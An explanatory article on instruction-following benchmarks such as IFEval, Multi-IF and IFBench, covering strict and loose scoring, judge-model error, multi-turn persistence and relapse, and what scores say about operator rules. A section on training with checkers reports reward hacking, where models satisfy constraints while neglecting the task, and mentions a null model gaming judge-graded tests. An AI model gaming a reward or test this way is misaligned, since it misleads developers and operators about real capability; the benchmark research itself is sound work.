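# Instruction-following benchmarks: IFEval, multi-turn adherence, and what their scores show about operator rules

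## What instruction-following tests measure and why their scores are disputed

An instruction-following benchmark tests whether a language model does what it is told. It has a set of prompts, each with one or more constraints, and a method for checking whether the model's response meets them. A constraint is a requirement that a response either meets or fails, such as using at most 50 words, avoiding commas, replying in French, or keeping a tone suitable for children. Scores are percentages. These benchmarks mostly don't measure factual accuracy, so a response that names the wrong inventor can still earn full marks for meeting a word limit.

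*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known of these tests, which consists of 541 prompts with constraints that a short program can check. Researchers have since built tests that run over many exchanges, tests in which one language model grades another, and tests that put the constraints where a business would put them. Developers now routinely use scores on such tests to evaluate new models. People who build the tests disagree about how well the scores predict how reliably a model will follow the rules of a business that deploys it.

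### How rules reach a model

A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. In a customer-service product, the list opens with the system prompt, where the operator (the business or developer that deploys the model) states its standing rules. Messages from the user (the person typing) then alternate with the model's earlier responses. A user message and the response to it make up one turn.

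The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise explains that developers send the full history every time by default. At turn ten, the model therefore receives the system prompt, the nine earlier exchanges and the newest question. If the system prompt sets a word limit and the tenth response exceeds it, the rule is usually not missing from the input. Very long conversations are an exception, because the history can exceed what a model can process. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the software then shortens the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material.

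Because developers supply the conversation history, they can also invent it. Anthropic's documentation allows "assistant" messages that no model wrote, and according to OpenAI's reference page *Create a conversation*, messages with that label are presumed to be the model's own earlier output. This is convenient for people who build tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives every model the same prewritten conversation, up to ten user messages long, and scores only the final response. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls such evaluation static, as opposed to interactive tests, where each response affects what comes next. Static tests make comparisons cleaner because all models receive identical text, but they also keep a model's own mistakes out of the history. For example, a model that would have exceeded a word limit at turn three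 never has to work through turns four to ten with its own overlong reply in the input.

OpenAI ranks its own rules above the operator's instructions and the operator's instructions above the user's, and it gives the model's previous responses no authority. (OpenAI reserves the label "system" for its own messages and labels the operator's "developer"; here, "system prompt" means the operator's text under either name.) Anthropic also ranks the operator above the user, and its *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how the operator can add a rule partway through a conversation and give it the same priority over the user's instructions.

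*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, likens the operator to a relatively trusted employer. If an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather and gives no reason, the model should assume there is one, presumably that customers might take its remarks as advice about delays. Operators may also confine the model to their core line of business. But they cannot override certain things that users are entitled to, and the more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the model should give it. A model that breaks an operator's rule has therefore not necessarily malfunctioned, so a fair test of operator rules has to use rules that the model has no good reason to refuse.

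### Three rules for a billing assistant

Suppose a telephone company deploys a model to answer customers' questions about their bills. The system prompt contains three rules: answer only billing questions, use at most 80 words, and always end with the sentence "You can see your bill in the app at any time." These are operator rules, which apply at every turn, whatever the customer wants, and the customer probably cannot see them.

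A program can check the 80-word limit by splitting the response at the spaces and counting the pieces. It can check the closing sentence by comparing the end of the response with the required text. Constraints that a program can check like this are called verifiable constraints, and the program is called a checker. IFEval's 25 types of constraint include both word limits and exact closing phrases. Whoever writes the checker must still decide whether "24/7" is one word and whether the closing sentence counts towards the 80.

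No simple program can tell whether a response follows the billing-only rule. Suppose a customer writes, "I was in Spain last week and had no signal. Do I still pay for those days?" Whether the customer has to pay is a billing question, but the missing signal is a fault in the network or the phone. A good response deals with the charge and either ignores the signal problem or refers the customer elsewhere for it. A search for the word "bill" would pass a response that discusses network settings for 70 words and mentions the bill at the end.

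A reader has to judge whether a response follows this rule, and the usual way to keep those judgments consistent is a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria for one response. Here it might have two criteria: the response tells the customer whether the days abroad are chargeable, and it doesn't troubleshoot the signal. Two readers are more likely to agree on these than on the broader question "did the assistant stick to billing?", but both criteria still require judgment. Readers would disagree, for example, about a response that advises the customer to restart the phone "before we look at the charges".

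### People, judge models and programs

When Zhou and colleagues introduced IFEval, they described the drawbacks of both human and automated graders. Human graders can easily judge the Spanish holiday example, but they are slow and expensive, and a second group may not reproduce the first group's results.

A cheaper alternative is a judge model, a language model that receives the response and the constraint and decides whether the response complies. Zhou and colleagues objected that the scores then depend on the judge's accuracy, which isn't guaranteed. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested four candidate judges on responses that two strong models had written to deliberately keep or break a constraint. The judge chosen for later use, an open model called GPT-oss-120B, wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant responses and wrongly passed only 0.7% of the others. If those rates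 are accurate, a model that never broke a constraint would score about 88% under that judge. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the models that wrote the responses, since the researchers checked only a subset by hand. Still, a judge that is mainly too strict distorts high scores the most, because most of the few failures it reports there may be its own errors.

Judges also differ from one another. When Xu and colleagues gave identical responses to three judge models, a model's score varied by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by as much as 8.7, depending on the judge. All three judges still ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. They conclude that judged scores are good for comparing models under one judge, but that an absolute score means little unless one knows which judge produced it. That seems right. If a benchmark's maintainers change the judge between two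 releases of a model, that change alone could shift the score by more than many of the gains that developers announce.

A program avoids both problems, because it gives the same response the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that very few instructions can be fully verified automatically. In their example, which is close to the telephone company's third rule, a model ends an email with the required postscript but puts it in bold, and the formatting marks make a naive comparison fail. To catch such cases, they added a more lenient score, which ignores formatting marks and, if needed, the first or last line of the response. This score can also pass responses that break the rule. If the billing assistant writes the required sentence and then adds "Hope this helps!" on a new line, the lenient score drops the last line and passes the response,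 even though it did not end as the operator wanted.

### What the operator may conclude from four points

The telephone company now learns that a new version of its model scores 92% on an instruction-following benchmark, up from 88% for the old version. On the most favorable reading, breaches have fallen by a third, from 12 in 100 to 8 in 100, which is a worthwhile improvement.

The score depends on whether the test counts responses or individual constraints. Suppose the old billing assistant writes 100 responses, each subject to three constraints. Six exceed the word limit, another four lack the closing sentence, and another two stray from billing. The assistant scores 88% if the test counts responses without a breach, but 96% if it counts constraints met, since it met 288 of 300. Removing four breaches raises the first score by four points, to 92%, and the second by just over one point,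 to a little over 97%. Neither score shows which breaches were removed. If the new version merely writes shorter answers, the two responses that strayed from billing are still there, and those may be the ones the company cares about.

A more basic difficulty is that the benchmark's constraints are not the company's. Xu and colleagues report that the leading models are now nearly perfect on IFEval, yet the best of the 14 models in their own test met every constraint on only 48.4% of the tasks that a program checks. Their constraints are harder (one kind requires a keyword at an exact position in the text), so the gap does not discredit the IFEval scores. It does show that a score of 92% describes how a model performs on a particular set of constraints, and the operator has to find out what that set has in common with its own rules.

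There are four main answers to what the company may conclude, and each has researchers who built tests in its spirit.

Some hold that constraints a program can check provide sound evidence. The verdicts are objective and reproducible, so a higher score on the same prompts cannot be due to the grader. On this view, the company has learned something about how well the model follows its rules on word limit and closing sentence, and perhaps about how carefully the model follows instructions in general.

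Others argue that only whole conversations are an adequate test. Canaverde and colleagues object that most tests stop after one turn or a few, while users continue the conversation, add requirements and change their minds. They measure per-turn accuracy, the share of conversations in which the response at a given turn meets every constraint that applies at that point. A gain on single messages doesn't show the company how well the model will follow instructions at turn ten.

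Another complaint is that the tests use unrealistic requests. People ask for a tone, an audience, a persona or a limited scope far more often than they forbid commas. Critics argue that a test omits most of what matters if it leaves out such requests because no program can check them. They prefer realistic requests scored against rubrics, even though the scoring then requires a judge model. AdvancedIF, on which Xu and colleagues based their own judged tasks, takes this approach, using prompts and criteria that people wrote. The billing-only rule is much closer to the constraints in such requests than to a ban on commas.

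The last answer is that operator rules need their own tests, because they sit in the system prompt and the model has to follow them even when users want something else. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), for example, puts 300 behavior policies from 30 industries into the system prompt, and some of its conversations begin with permitted requests and drift towards forbidden ones. By this standard, the company should not rely on the 92% until somebody has tested the model on rules like the company's, with customers who push against them.

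One can accept parts of several of these answers, and much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is whether gains carry over to rules and wordings that the test did not contain. If they do, a cheap test with a checker can replace many expensive ones, and the case for separate operator tests weakens. Another is whether adherence declines as a conversation goes on. Canaverde and colleagues found that it does over 50 turns, even with a single constraint. Xu and colleagues saw no such effect between four and ten turns, and attribute the difficulty to the number of constraints that must hold at once. Many billing inquiries probably end within ten turns, so it matters to the company which finding applies to it.

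On a test the size of IFEval, a four-point gain amounts to about 22 prompts, few enough that chance or a change of wording might explain it. Even if the gain is real, a model that reaches 92% still breaks a rule in eight of every hundred responses. The company can tolerate those failures if the responses only lack a closing sentence, but perhaps not if they give a customer advice it never meant to give.

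## The case for rules a program can check

People who trust verifiable constraints rely mostly on IFEval, whose prompts are ordinary requests with formal conditions attached. In one, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, giving the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. Only the word limit counts towards the score, and almost any sensible response meets it because the question needs only a short answer.

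### What the benchmark contains

Zhou and colleagues drew up 25 types of constraint in nine groups, choosing types they considered easy to check or common in real applications. The examples below come from prompts listed for each type in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "replied" at least twice |
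| Language | 1 | Respond only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.P.S" |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the question word for word, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Write only in lowercase |
| Start and end | 2 | Put the whole response in double quotation marks |
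| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Most instruction types have blanks to fill in, such as a number or a keyword, so "at least 400 words" and "fewer than 487 words" belong to the same type.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts in four steps. They began with simple requests such as "write an essay" and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. Random choice produces contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model, given a few worked examples, to find illogical prompts and then removed them. They then had a language model rephrase the remaining prompts. Without this step, a high score might only mean that the tested model handles one particular phrasing well. Finally, they read and edited the prompts one by one.

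*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses IFEval to compare ways of making a model write faster. It counts 834 constraints in the benchmark's 541 prompts, or about 1.5 per prompt.

### Strict and loose scores

The strict verdict on a response *r* and a constraint *c* is simple:

strict(*r*, *c*) = 1 if *r* meets *c*, and 0 otherwise.

The loose verdict applies the same check to several versions of the response:

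loose(*r*, *c*) = 1 if strict(*t*(*r*), *c*) = 1 for at least one version *t*(*r*), and 0 otherwise.

To produce the versions, the program can delete the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:"), and the last line (to skip endings like "Hope it helps."). It can apply or omit each deletion, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. One of them is the untouched response, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict score for the same responses.

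Each kind of verdict yields two scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that it met.

Suppose a customer asks the telephone company's assistant to explain roaming charges in at most 50 words, without commas, and to finish with the exact sentence "Check the app for details." The assistant writes:

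> Here is a short explanation:
>
> Roaming charges apply when your phone connects to a foreign network. Your plan includes free roaming in the European Union but calls from other countries cost extra. You pay only for days on which you use the phone abroad. Check the app for details.
>
> Hope this helps!

The response has no commas, but it runs to 52 words and doesn't end with the required sentence.

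| Constraint | Strict | Loose | Why the loose verdict differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | met | met | It doesn't |
| Required last sentence | broken | met | Without its last line, the response ends correctly |
| At most 50 words | broken | met | Without its first line, the response has 47 words |

On this one response, the assistant scores 0% on prompt-level strict accuracy, 33% on instruction-level strict accuracy, and 100% on both loose scores.

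Zhou and colleagues would count the strict verdict on the last sentence as a false negative, which the trimming corrects, although IFEval's wording of this constraint forbids any words after the phrase. The loose verdict on the word limit is a false positive, because the customer receives 52 words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk with the same kind of example, and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The program also tests the versions separately for each constraint, so a response can pass every constraint even if no single version meets them all.

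Two models can rank differently on prompt-level and instruction-level scores. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, one version of a model met every constraint on 379 prompts and another on 375, but the second met more constraints in total, 646 against 644. These differences are too small to show which version is better.

### From 77% to the high nineties

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, but cautioned that the two differ too much in size for a direct comparison. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on prompt-level strict accuracy, 79.3% on prompt-level loose, 83.6% on instruction-level strict and 85.4% on instruction-level loose. Its score for the same responses thus varied by 8.5 percentage points depending on the measure. PaLM 2 S's scores varied more, from 43.1% on prompt-level strict accuracy to 59%.

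Researchers have not settled on which of these scores to report. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) uses prompt-level strict accuracy and calls it the standard, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores and calls that the standard protocol. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averages the two strict scores, and *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses instruction-level loose accuracy. Applied to GPT-4's 2023 responses, these four conventions would give 76.9%, 81.3%, 80.2% and 85.4%, so a developer could report a gain of more than eight points by switching conventions without changing the model.

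Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% by prompt-level strict accuracy, after correcting faulty prompts. Developers report similar or higher scores for newer models, but often label the scores only "IFEval", without naming the metric. Examples include the tables in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and a table that Alibaba Cloud published for its Qwen3.5 model.

| Model | IFEval score | Source of the figure | Which score |
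|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | Zhou and colleagues | Prompt-level strict |
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | Zhou and colleagues | Prompt-level strict |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | Dong and colleagues | Prompt-level strict, corrected prompts |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9% | Alibaba Cloud | Not given in the table |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 92.6% | Alibaba Cloud | Not given in the table |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | Alibaba Cloud | Not given in the table |
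| GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | Alibaba Cloud | Not given in the table |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 98.9% | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Not given in the table |

These figures don't show that Gemma 4 follows instructions better than GPT-5. Google reports 90.4% for an older model, Gemma 3 27B, but Dong and colleagues measured it at 84.3%. More lenient scoring could produce a difference of that size.

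A shared definition doesn't remove the problem either. Dong and colleagues report a prompt-level strict accuracy of 87.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports only 73.8% on the same measure, with the model's reasoning mode switched on. The corrected prompts may explain part of this gap, and details of the setup could explain more. Some researchers cut responses off after 1,280 tokens (word fragments), while *Occamy-1.0* allows 32,768, and a response that hits the limit cannot end with a required phrase. Although a checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, a model's text changes with the setup. The telephone company can therefore compare scores only when one tester obtained them all using the same setup.

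### Why trust a program

Judge models can favor a confident tone, a long answer or models from their own developer, and people can exploit these biases. A program that checks rules has none of them. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which chose IFEval for this reason, cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which a "null model" gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt and reached top scores on three well-known tests graded by judge models.

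Judges make many mistakes even when no one is trying to fool them. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) had 22 judge models rank responses by how well they followed instructions. It measured agreement with the correct ranking by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Human readers reached 0.755 and the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, while models built to score responses stayed below 0.2. The judges mainly failed to detect violations, and they did worse as the responses got better. The judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose mostly made the opposite error, reporting violations that weren't there, so each new judge needs its own validation.

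Checkers contain mistakes too, but anyone can find them by reading the code, as Dong and colleagues did for IFEval. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the checker could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker is set to require fewer than six. Some prompts are impossible to follow, such as one that requires the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and to avoid commas. Another 29 prompts require all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning English, although the checker accepts only English. The verdicts are objective in that they are the same for everyone, but they can still be wrong. Unlike a judge model's mistakes, a mistake in the code is gone from every later test once somebody corrects it.

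Programmatic grading also makes it easy to break a score down by type of constraint. On their extended version of IFEval, Dong and colleagues found that six strong models averaged 99% on adding a title but only 74% on controlling how often a letter appears. For the telephone company, such a breakdown is worth more than the total. GPT-4.1 scored 97% on ending with a required phrase and 85% on word counts, whereas GPT-5 scored 99% and 96%. An operator with a strict word limit learns from this that the newer model is likely to help, and that the closing sentence was probably not the main problem. (The word-count figures also include requests for "around" a certain number of words, which are harder than upper limits, so the company's own rule may fare somewhat better.)

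Another argument for simple constraints is that following them reliably is, as Dong and colleagues put it, "a necessary condition" for handling more complex instructions and longer conversations. On this view, a model that can't keep to 50 words when it has only one other thing to remember shouldn't be expected to follow a page of policies. The argument works better for some constraints than for others. A model may miscount the letter "i" because it reads text in fragments larger than single letters, yet it could still refuse every question that isn't about billing. Where the argument does hold, a low score rules out reliable performance on harder instructions, but a high score leaves the question open.

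There is also some evidence that IFEval measures something other tests miss. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compares methods for picking a small, high-quality subset of training data. The methods improved performance on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full set did better on IFEval. A company that chose a model by its general test results could therefore overlook a weakness in following instructions.

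### Are the constraints too artificial?

Some IFEval prompts ask for things few people want, such as two answers separated by six asterisks, and Zhou and colleagues planned to make later prompts more relevant to real applications. Critics add that the score doesn't measure whether the model did the task itself. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a story with some conversation, told from a man's perspective, in which the letter "i" appears at most twice. The checker counts only the letter, so a model that outputs a single letter and no story passes.

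One reply is that a test can be useful even if nobody would ever make its requests. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) defends its strange instructions by comparing them with an IQ test, whose puzzles do not occur in daily life but are supposed to measure an ability that matters there. Odd constraints are also rarely met by accident. Hardly any story happens to avoid the letter "i", so a real story that does almost certainly owes this to the instruction. A polite, competent assistant, by contrast, will often stay on the subject of billing without any rule, so its good behavior reveals little about whether it read the system prompt. The 487-word limit for the ice rink question looks more natural than a ban on "i", but a model that ignored it would almost always pass.

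*Inverse IFEval* also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with IQ tests, because it found much lower scores. Its instructions go against habits that models acquire in training. One asks for advice on several aspects of a problem without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 73.7% on the English version, which judge models grade. If artificial constraints measured one general ability to follow instructions, scores would be unlikely to drop so far just because the instructions go against a model's habits. An operator whose rules do so, say by forbidding apologies, should expect lower compliance than the IFEval score suggests.

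Many operators have a practical need for constraints like IFEval's. Two of the telephone company's three rules belong to IFEval's types, and software that passes a model's output to another program may depend on valid JSON, a standard data format that IFEval also tests. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that further trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, for its own corporate use. The model improved on constraints that code can verify. On an in-house test based on real production requests, the share of examples that passed strict criteria rose from 68% to 81%. The company designed both the training and the test, so this is weaker evidence than an independent trial, but it still indicates that progress on checkable rules probably has some value outside the benchmark.

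The most persuasive part of the objection is that IFEval doesn't check whether a response does the task. A customer who asks about a charge needs a reply that answers the question as well as being short, but a billing assistant that replied only "You can see your bill in the app at any time" would get full marks on IFEval.

### Can a score near the ceiling still separate models?

IFEval could easily distinguish strong models from weak ones when GPT-4 failed nearly a quarter of the prompts, but this has become difficult. The six models in the Alibaba Cloud table all score between 90.9% and 94.8%. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 95.0% on its page for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which is higher than the company's figure for the 397-billion-parameter version. It seems unlikely that the smaller model really follows instructions better. Both score 76.5% on IFBench, a later benchmark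 that also uses program-checked constraints, but of new types.

In another table from Qwen, GPT-OSS-120B and two older Qwen models all score 88.9% on IFEval, but their IFBench scores are 69.0%, 61.5% and 51.5%. An operator who looked only at IFEval would have seen no difference between them.

The smallest Gemma 4 model scores high on IFEval but fails most of a simulated customer service test. From that model (2.3 billion parameters) to the largest in the family, IFEval scores rise by only 4.3 points, from 94.6% to 98.9%, while IFBench scores double from 38% to 76%. Google's table also includes Tau2, in which a model deals with simulated customers. On its telecom part, which is close to the telephone company's planned use, the smallest model scores 19.7% and the largest 69.3%. Tau2 also requires the model to use software tools and solve the customer's problem, so broken rules explain only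 some of those failures.

Small differences between high IFEval scores can mean large relative differences in failure rate. If the smallest Gemma model fails 5.4% of the time and the largest 1.1%, the smallest fails about five times as often, and an operator with a million conversations a month would notice. But the largest model has so few failures left that they may reflect errors in the benchmark as much as errors by the model. If Google's figure is prompt-level, that model failed on about six prompts, and Dong and colleagues found prompts in the original set that no response can satisfy.

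IFBench shows that this problem comes from IFEval's particular constraints, not from checking rules with a program. Researchers can write harder rules that a program can check just as easily. IFEval still works as a minimum standard, since a model that scores 75% today has an obvious weakness, but it no longer helps much in choosing between good models.

### When developers train on the checker

Scores rose so quickly partly because checkers are useful for training as well as testing. Teaching a model to follow instructions requires a large number of responses marked right or wrong, and a program can mark millions.

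Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, automated even the writing of the rules and checkers. In their method, AutoIF, a language model expands a short handwritten list of constraints into a much longer one, then writes several checkers and test cases for each constraint. The researchers discard checkers that don't run or that disagree too often with the test cases. The model also translates each remaining checker back into an ordinary instruction, and the researchers drop the constraint if the translation contradicts the original.

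They then attach the surviving constraints to real user questions, have the model write responses, and run the checkers on them. A further model rating filters out combinations that make no sense, such as a news article of at most two words. The researchers train the model to imitate responses that pass. They can also pair these with responses that failed and train the model to prefer the ones that passed. With this method, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 90.4% on IFEval's instruction-level loose accuracy, the most generous of the benchmark's four scores. The researchers describe this as the first result above 90%. Alibaba used the method for its Qwen2-Instruct models.

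Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the checker more directly. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the checker passes or fails each one, and training makes responses like the ones that passed more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes such training on prompts with one to ten constraints from IFEval's list of types. Its developers added 60,000 examples by combining real user prompts with constraints from the same list.

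A model trained this way has practiced the kinds of rules on which IFEval later tests it. Developers commonly remove copies of the test prompts from their training data, as *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* did, but the same types of constraint remain, so a model that has never seen the ice rink question may still have practiced word limits thousands of times. By contrast, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* reports that its training constraints did not overlap with IFEval's types, which makes a gain on IFEval better evidence of a general improvement.

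Training on the same types of instruction is legitimate. If the telephone company needs short responses, it benefits from a model that has practiced word limits, whatever the developer's reason for teaching them. But after such training, a higher IFEval score becomes doubtful evidence that a model reads instructions more carefully in general. Skill with commas and capitals was plausibly a by-product of careful reading before developers trained on checkers, but now they may have taught it separately.

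Training a model to pass the checker can also make its responses worse. In training, the single letter that passes as a story earns the same reward as a good story that obeys the rule, and it is much easier to produce. *LIFT* (2026) reports that models trained on such rewards learn to satisfy the constraints at the expense of the main task, a form of reward hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, noticed the same decline, so they had a second model assess the quality of responses that passed the checker and made the reward depend on that assessment too. *LIFT* objects that this measures general quality without separating whether the response did the task from whether it obeyed the constraints. The remedy also gives up part of what made checkers attractive, because the reward again depends on a model's assessment.

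## The case for scoring the whole conversation

An IFEval prompt contains all its constraints at once, and the test ends with the first response. In a conversation with the telephone company's assistant, a customer may ask about a charge, add a request of her own and drop it two messages later, while the operator's word limit applies throughout. A model may handle single messages very well and still lose track of which rules are in force by the fifth message. For this reason, some researchers score whole conversations. He, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim in *Multi-IF* that most real exchanges with chatbots are long, often ten turns or more, though they give no usage figures.

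### What the designer of a multi-turn test has to decide

Designers who write the user's messages in advance can also write the model's earlier responses, or they can let the model continue from its own, as He and colleagues do. If the model continues from its own responses, early mistakes stay in the input and can compound. Li and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, MT-Eval, found such compounding. Most models did much worse over several turns than on single messages, and worse still when the relevant text was further back. The drawback of using the model's own responses is that a difference between two models at turn three may come from something that happened at turn one.

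A third option is to have another language model play the user and respond to the tested model. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) objects that such conversations drift in uncontrolled ways and that the simulated user may favor models from its own family.

With a fixed history, only the last response is worth scoring, because the tested model wrote none of the others. If the model writes every response, the tester can score each one and see where the model stops following instructions.

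The designer also decides whether and how the rules change during the conversation. Each message can add a constraint while the earlier ones stay in force, or the user can replace a constraint (five bullet points instead of three) or withdraw it. MultiChallenge, a benchmark from Scale Labs, includes a simpler case in which instructions from the first user message apply until the end. If rules can change, the tester needs a record of which constraints apply at each turn. Otherwise, the checker will mark a model down for obeying the user.

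Finally, a multi-turn test has to combine many verdicts into one score. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for Brazilian Portuguese, averages strict accuracy over three turns. *MMMT-IF* (2024), a test with conversations about images, computes the share of all instructions given so far that a response follows. Even the people who wrote its reference answers scored only 94% per turn on that measure. A stricter test might give credit only to conversations in which the model follows every instruction.

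### Persistence, relapse and conversation success

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, a study of how to train models to follow changing rules, separate two ways of going wrong. A model can stop obeying a constraint that still applies, or it can go on obeying one that the user has withdrawn. Let *A*(*t*) be the set of constraints in force at turn *t*, and *R*(*t*) the set of constraints that the user has withdrawn or replaced by then. The main measures are:

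per-turn accuracy(*t*) = share of conversations in which the response at turn *t* meets every constraint in *A*(*t*)

persistence(*t*) = constraints in *A*(*t*) that the response meets ÷ all constraints in *A*(*t*)

relapse(*t*) = constraints in *R*(*t*) that the response still meets ÷ all constraints in *R*(*t*)

conversation success = share of conversations in which persistence is 1 and relapse is 0 at every turn

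Measuring relapse takes some care because a response can satisfy a withdrawn rule by accident. If a user first forbids the word "very" and then allows it, a response without "very" doesn't show a relapse. Varshney and Yadav found that about 95% of a model's ordinary responses lacked the word anyway. They therefore count only constraints that a model's unconstrained responses meet at most 10% of the time. They also exclude cases in which the new rule implies the old one. If the limit drops from 80 words to 50, for example, a 45-word answer meets the old limit simply by following the new one.

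In a hypothetical conversation with the telephone company's assistant, the operator's 80-word limit and required closing sentence about the app apply to every reply. This example omits the billing-only rule because no program can check it. At turn two, the customer asks the assistant to start every reply with "Case 4471" so that she can file the replies. At turn four, she tells it to stop. The assistant makes two mistakes. Its third reply is 95 words long, and its fourth still starts with the case number.

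| Turn | Constraints in force | Response | Every constraint met? | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word limit, closing sentence | Meets both | Yes | 2/2 | – |
| 2 | Word limit, closing sentence, case number | Meets all three | Yes | 3/3 | – |
| 3 | Word limit, closing sentence, case number | Too long | No | 2/3 | – |
| 4 | Word limit, closing sentence | Meets both, but still gives the case number | Yes | 2/2 | 1/1 |
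| 5 | Word limit, closing sentence | Meets both, no case number | Yes | 2/2 | 0/1 |

These five responses earn the following scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Final-turn accuracy | Turn 5 only | 100% |
| Persistence, averaged over turns | (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 | 93% |
| Mean per-turn accuracy | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Relapse, averaged over turns 4 and 5 (lower is better) | (1 + 0) ÷ 2 | 50% |
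| Conversation success | Breaches at turns 3 and 4 | 0% |

Final-turn accuracy depends heavily on where a mistake falls. If the overlong response had come at turn five instead of turn three, final-turn accuracy would have dropped from 100% to 0%, while mean per-turn accuracy would have stayed at 80%. Neither per-turn accuracy nor persistence counts the unwanted case number at turn four as an error, because the assistant broke no rule that was still in force. If a tester counted "stop giving the case number" as a new constraint, mean per-turn accuracy would be 60%.

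Conversation success records both mistakes but gives this conversation the same score as one in which every response broke every rule. It also falls as conversations get longer. If a model gets each turn right 95% of the time, and one turn doesn't affect the next, it completes 77% of five-turn conversations without a breach but only 60% of ten-turn ones. Success rates are therefore comparable only between conversations of similar length.

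The right measure for the company depends on the rule. Per-turn accuracy is good enough for the closing sentence, but conversation success is the better measure if a single unauthorized promise of a refund could bind the company. The gap between the measures is large in practice. Varshney and Yadav tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 240 conversations of four to eight turns. It obeyed 79% of the constraints in force and relapsed on 11% of the withdrawn ones that counted, but only 27.5% of its conversations had no violations or relapses.

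### Multi-IF adds two turns to IFEval

Multi-IF, which He and colleagues built at Meta, starts each English conversation with an original IFEval prompt. For each of the next two turns, they picked a type of constraint at random and had a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, write a user message that adds it. One message might forbid commas, and the next might require capital letters. The third response must follow every instruction the user has given.

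Random choice again produced contradictions, such as a request for a short summary followed by a demand for at least 800 words. The language model flagged these and people filtered them out. The model also translated many of the conversations into French, Russian, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese, except for constraints that make no sense in the other language (Chinese has no capital letters). Annotators rewrote about 15% of the translations. The final set has 4,501 conversations, 909 of them in English.

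He and colleagues tested 14 models in 2024. The table shows seven of them, with scores averaged over the eight languages.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.7% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4% | 78.2% | 70.7% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 21.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.7% | 71.5% | 60.9% | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 70.5% | 63.4% | 18.3 |
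| Mistral Large 2 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.8% | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 14.6 |

Every model lost accuracy at every turn, but some lost much more than others, which is the better argument for multi-turn tests. Mistral Large 2 beat the small Llama model by almost 12 points at turn one and by less than one point at turn three. In English, o1-preview ranked seventh at turn one and second at turn three. An operator who picked a model by its first-turn accuracy could have picked the wrong one for longer conversations.

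The study's best-known figure, o1-preview's fall of 17 points, is an average over languages that overstates the model's decline in English. Its English score fell by 8.3 points, from 85.6% to 77.3%, while its Russian score fell by 30.4. The average mixes the difficulty of longer conversations with the difficulty of following instructions in languages the model handles less well, and the two evidently make each other worse.

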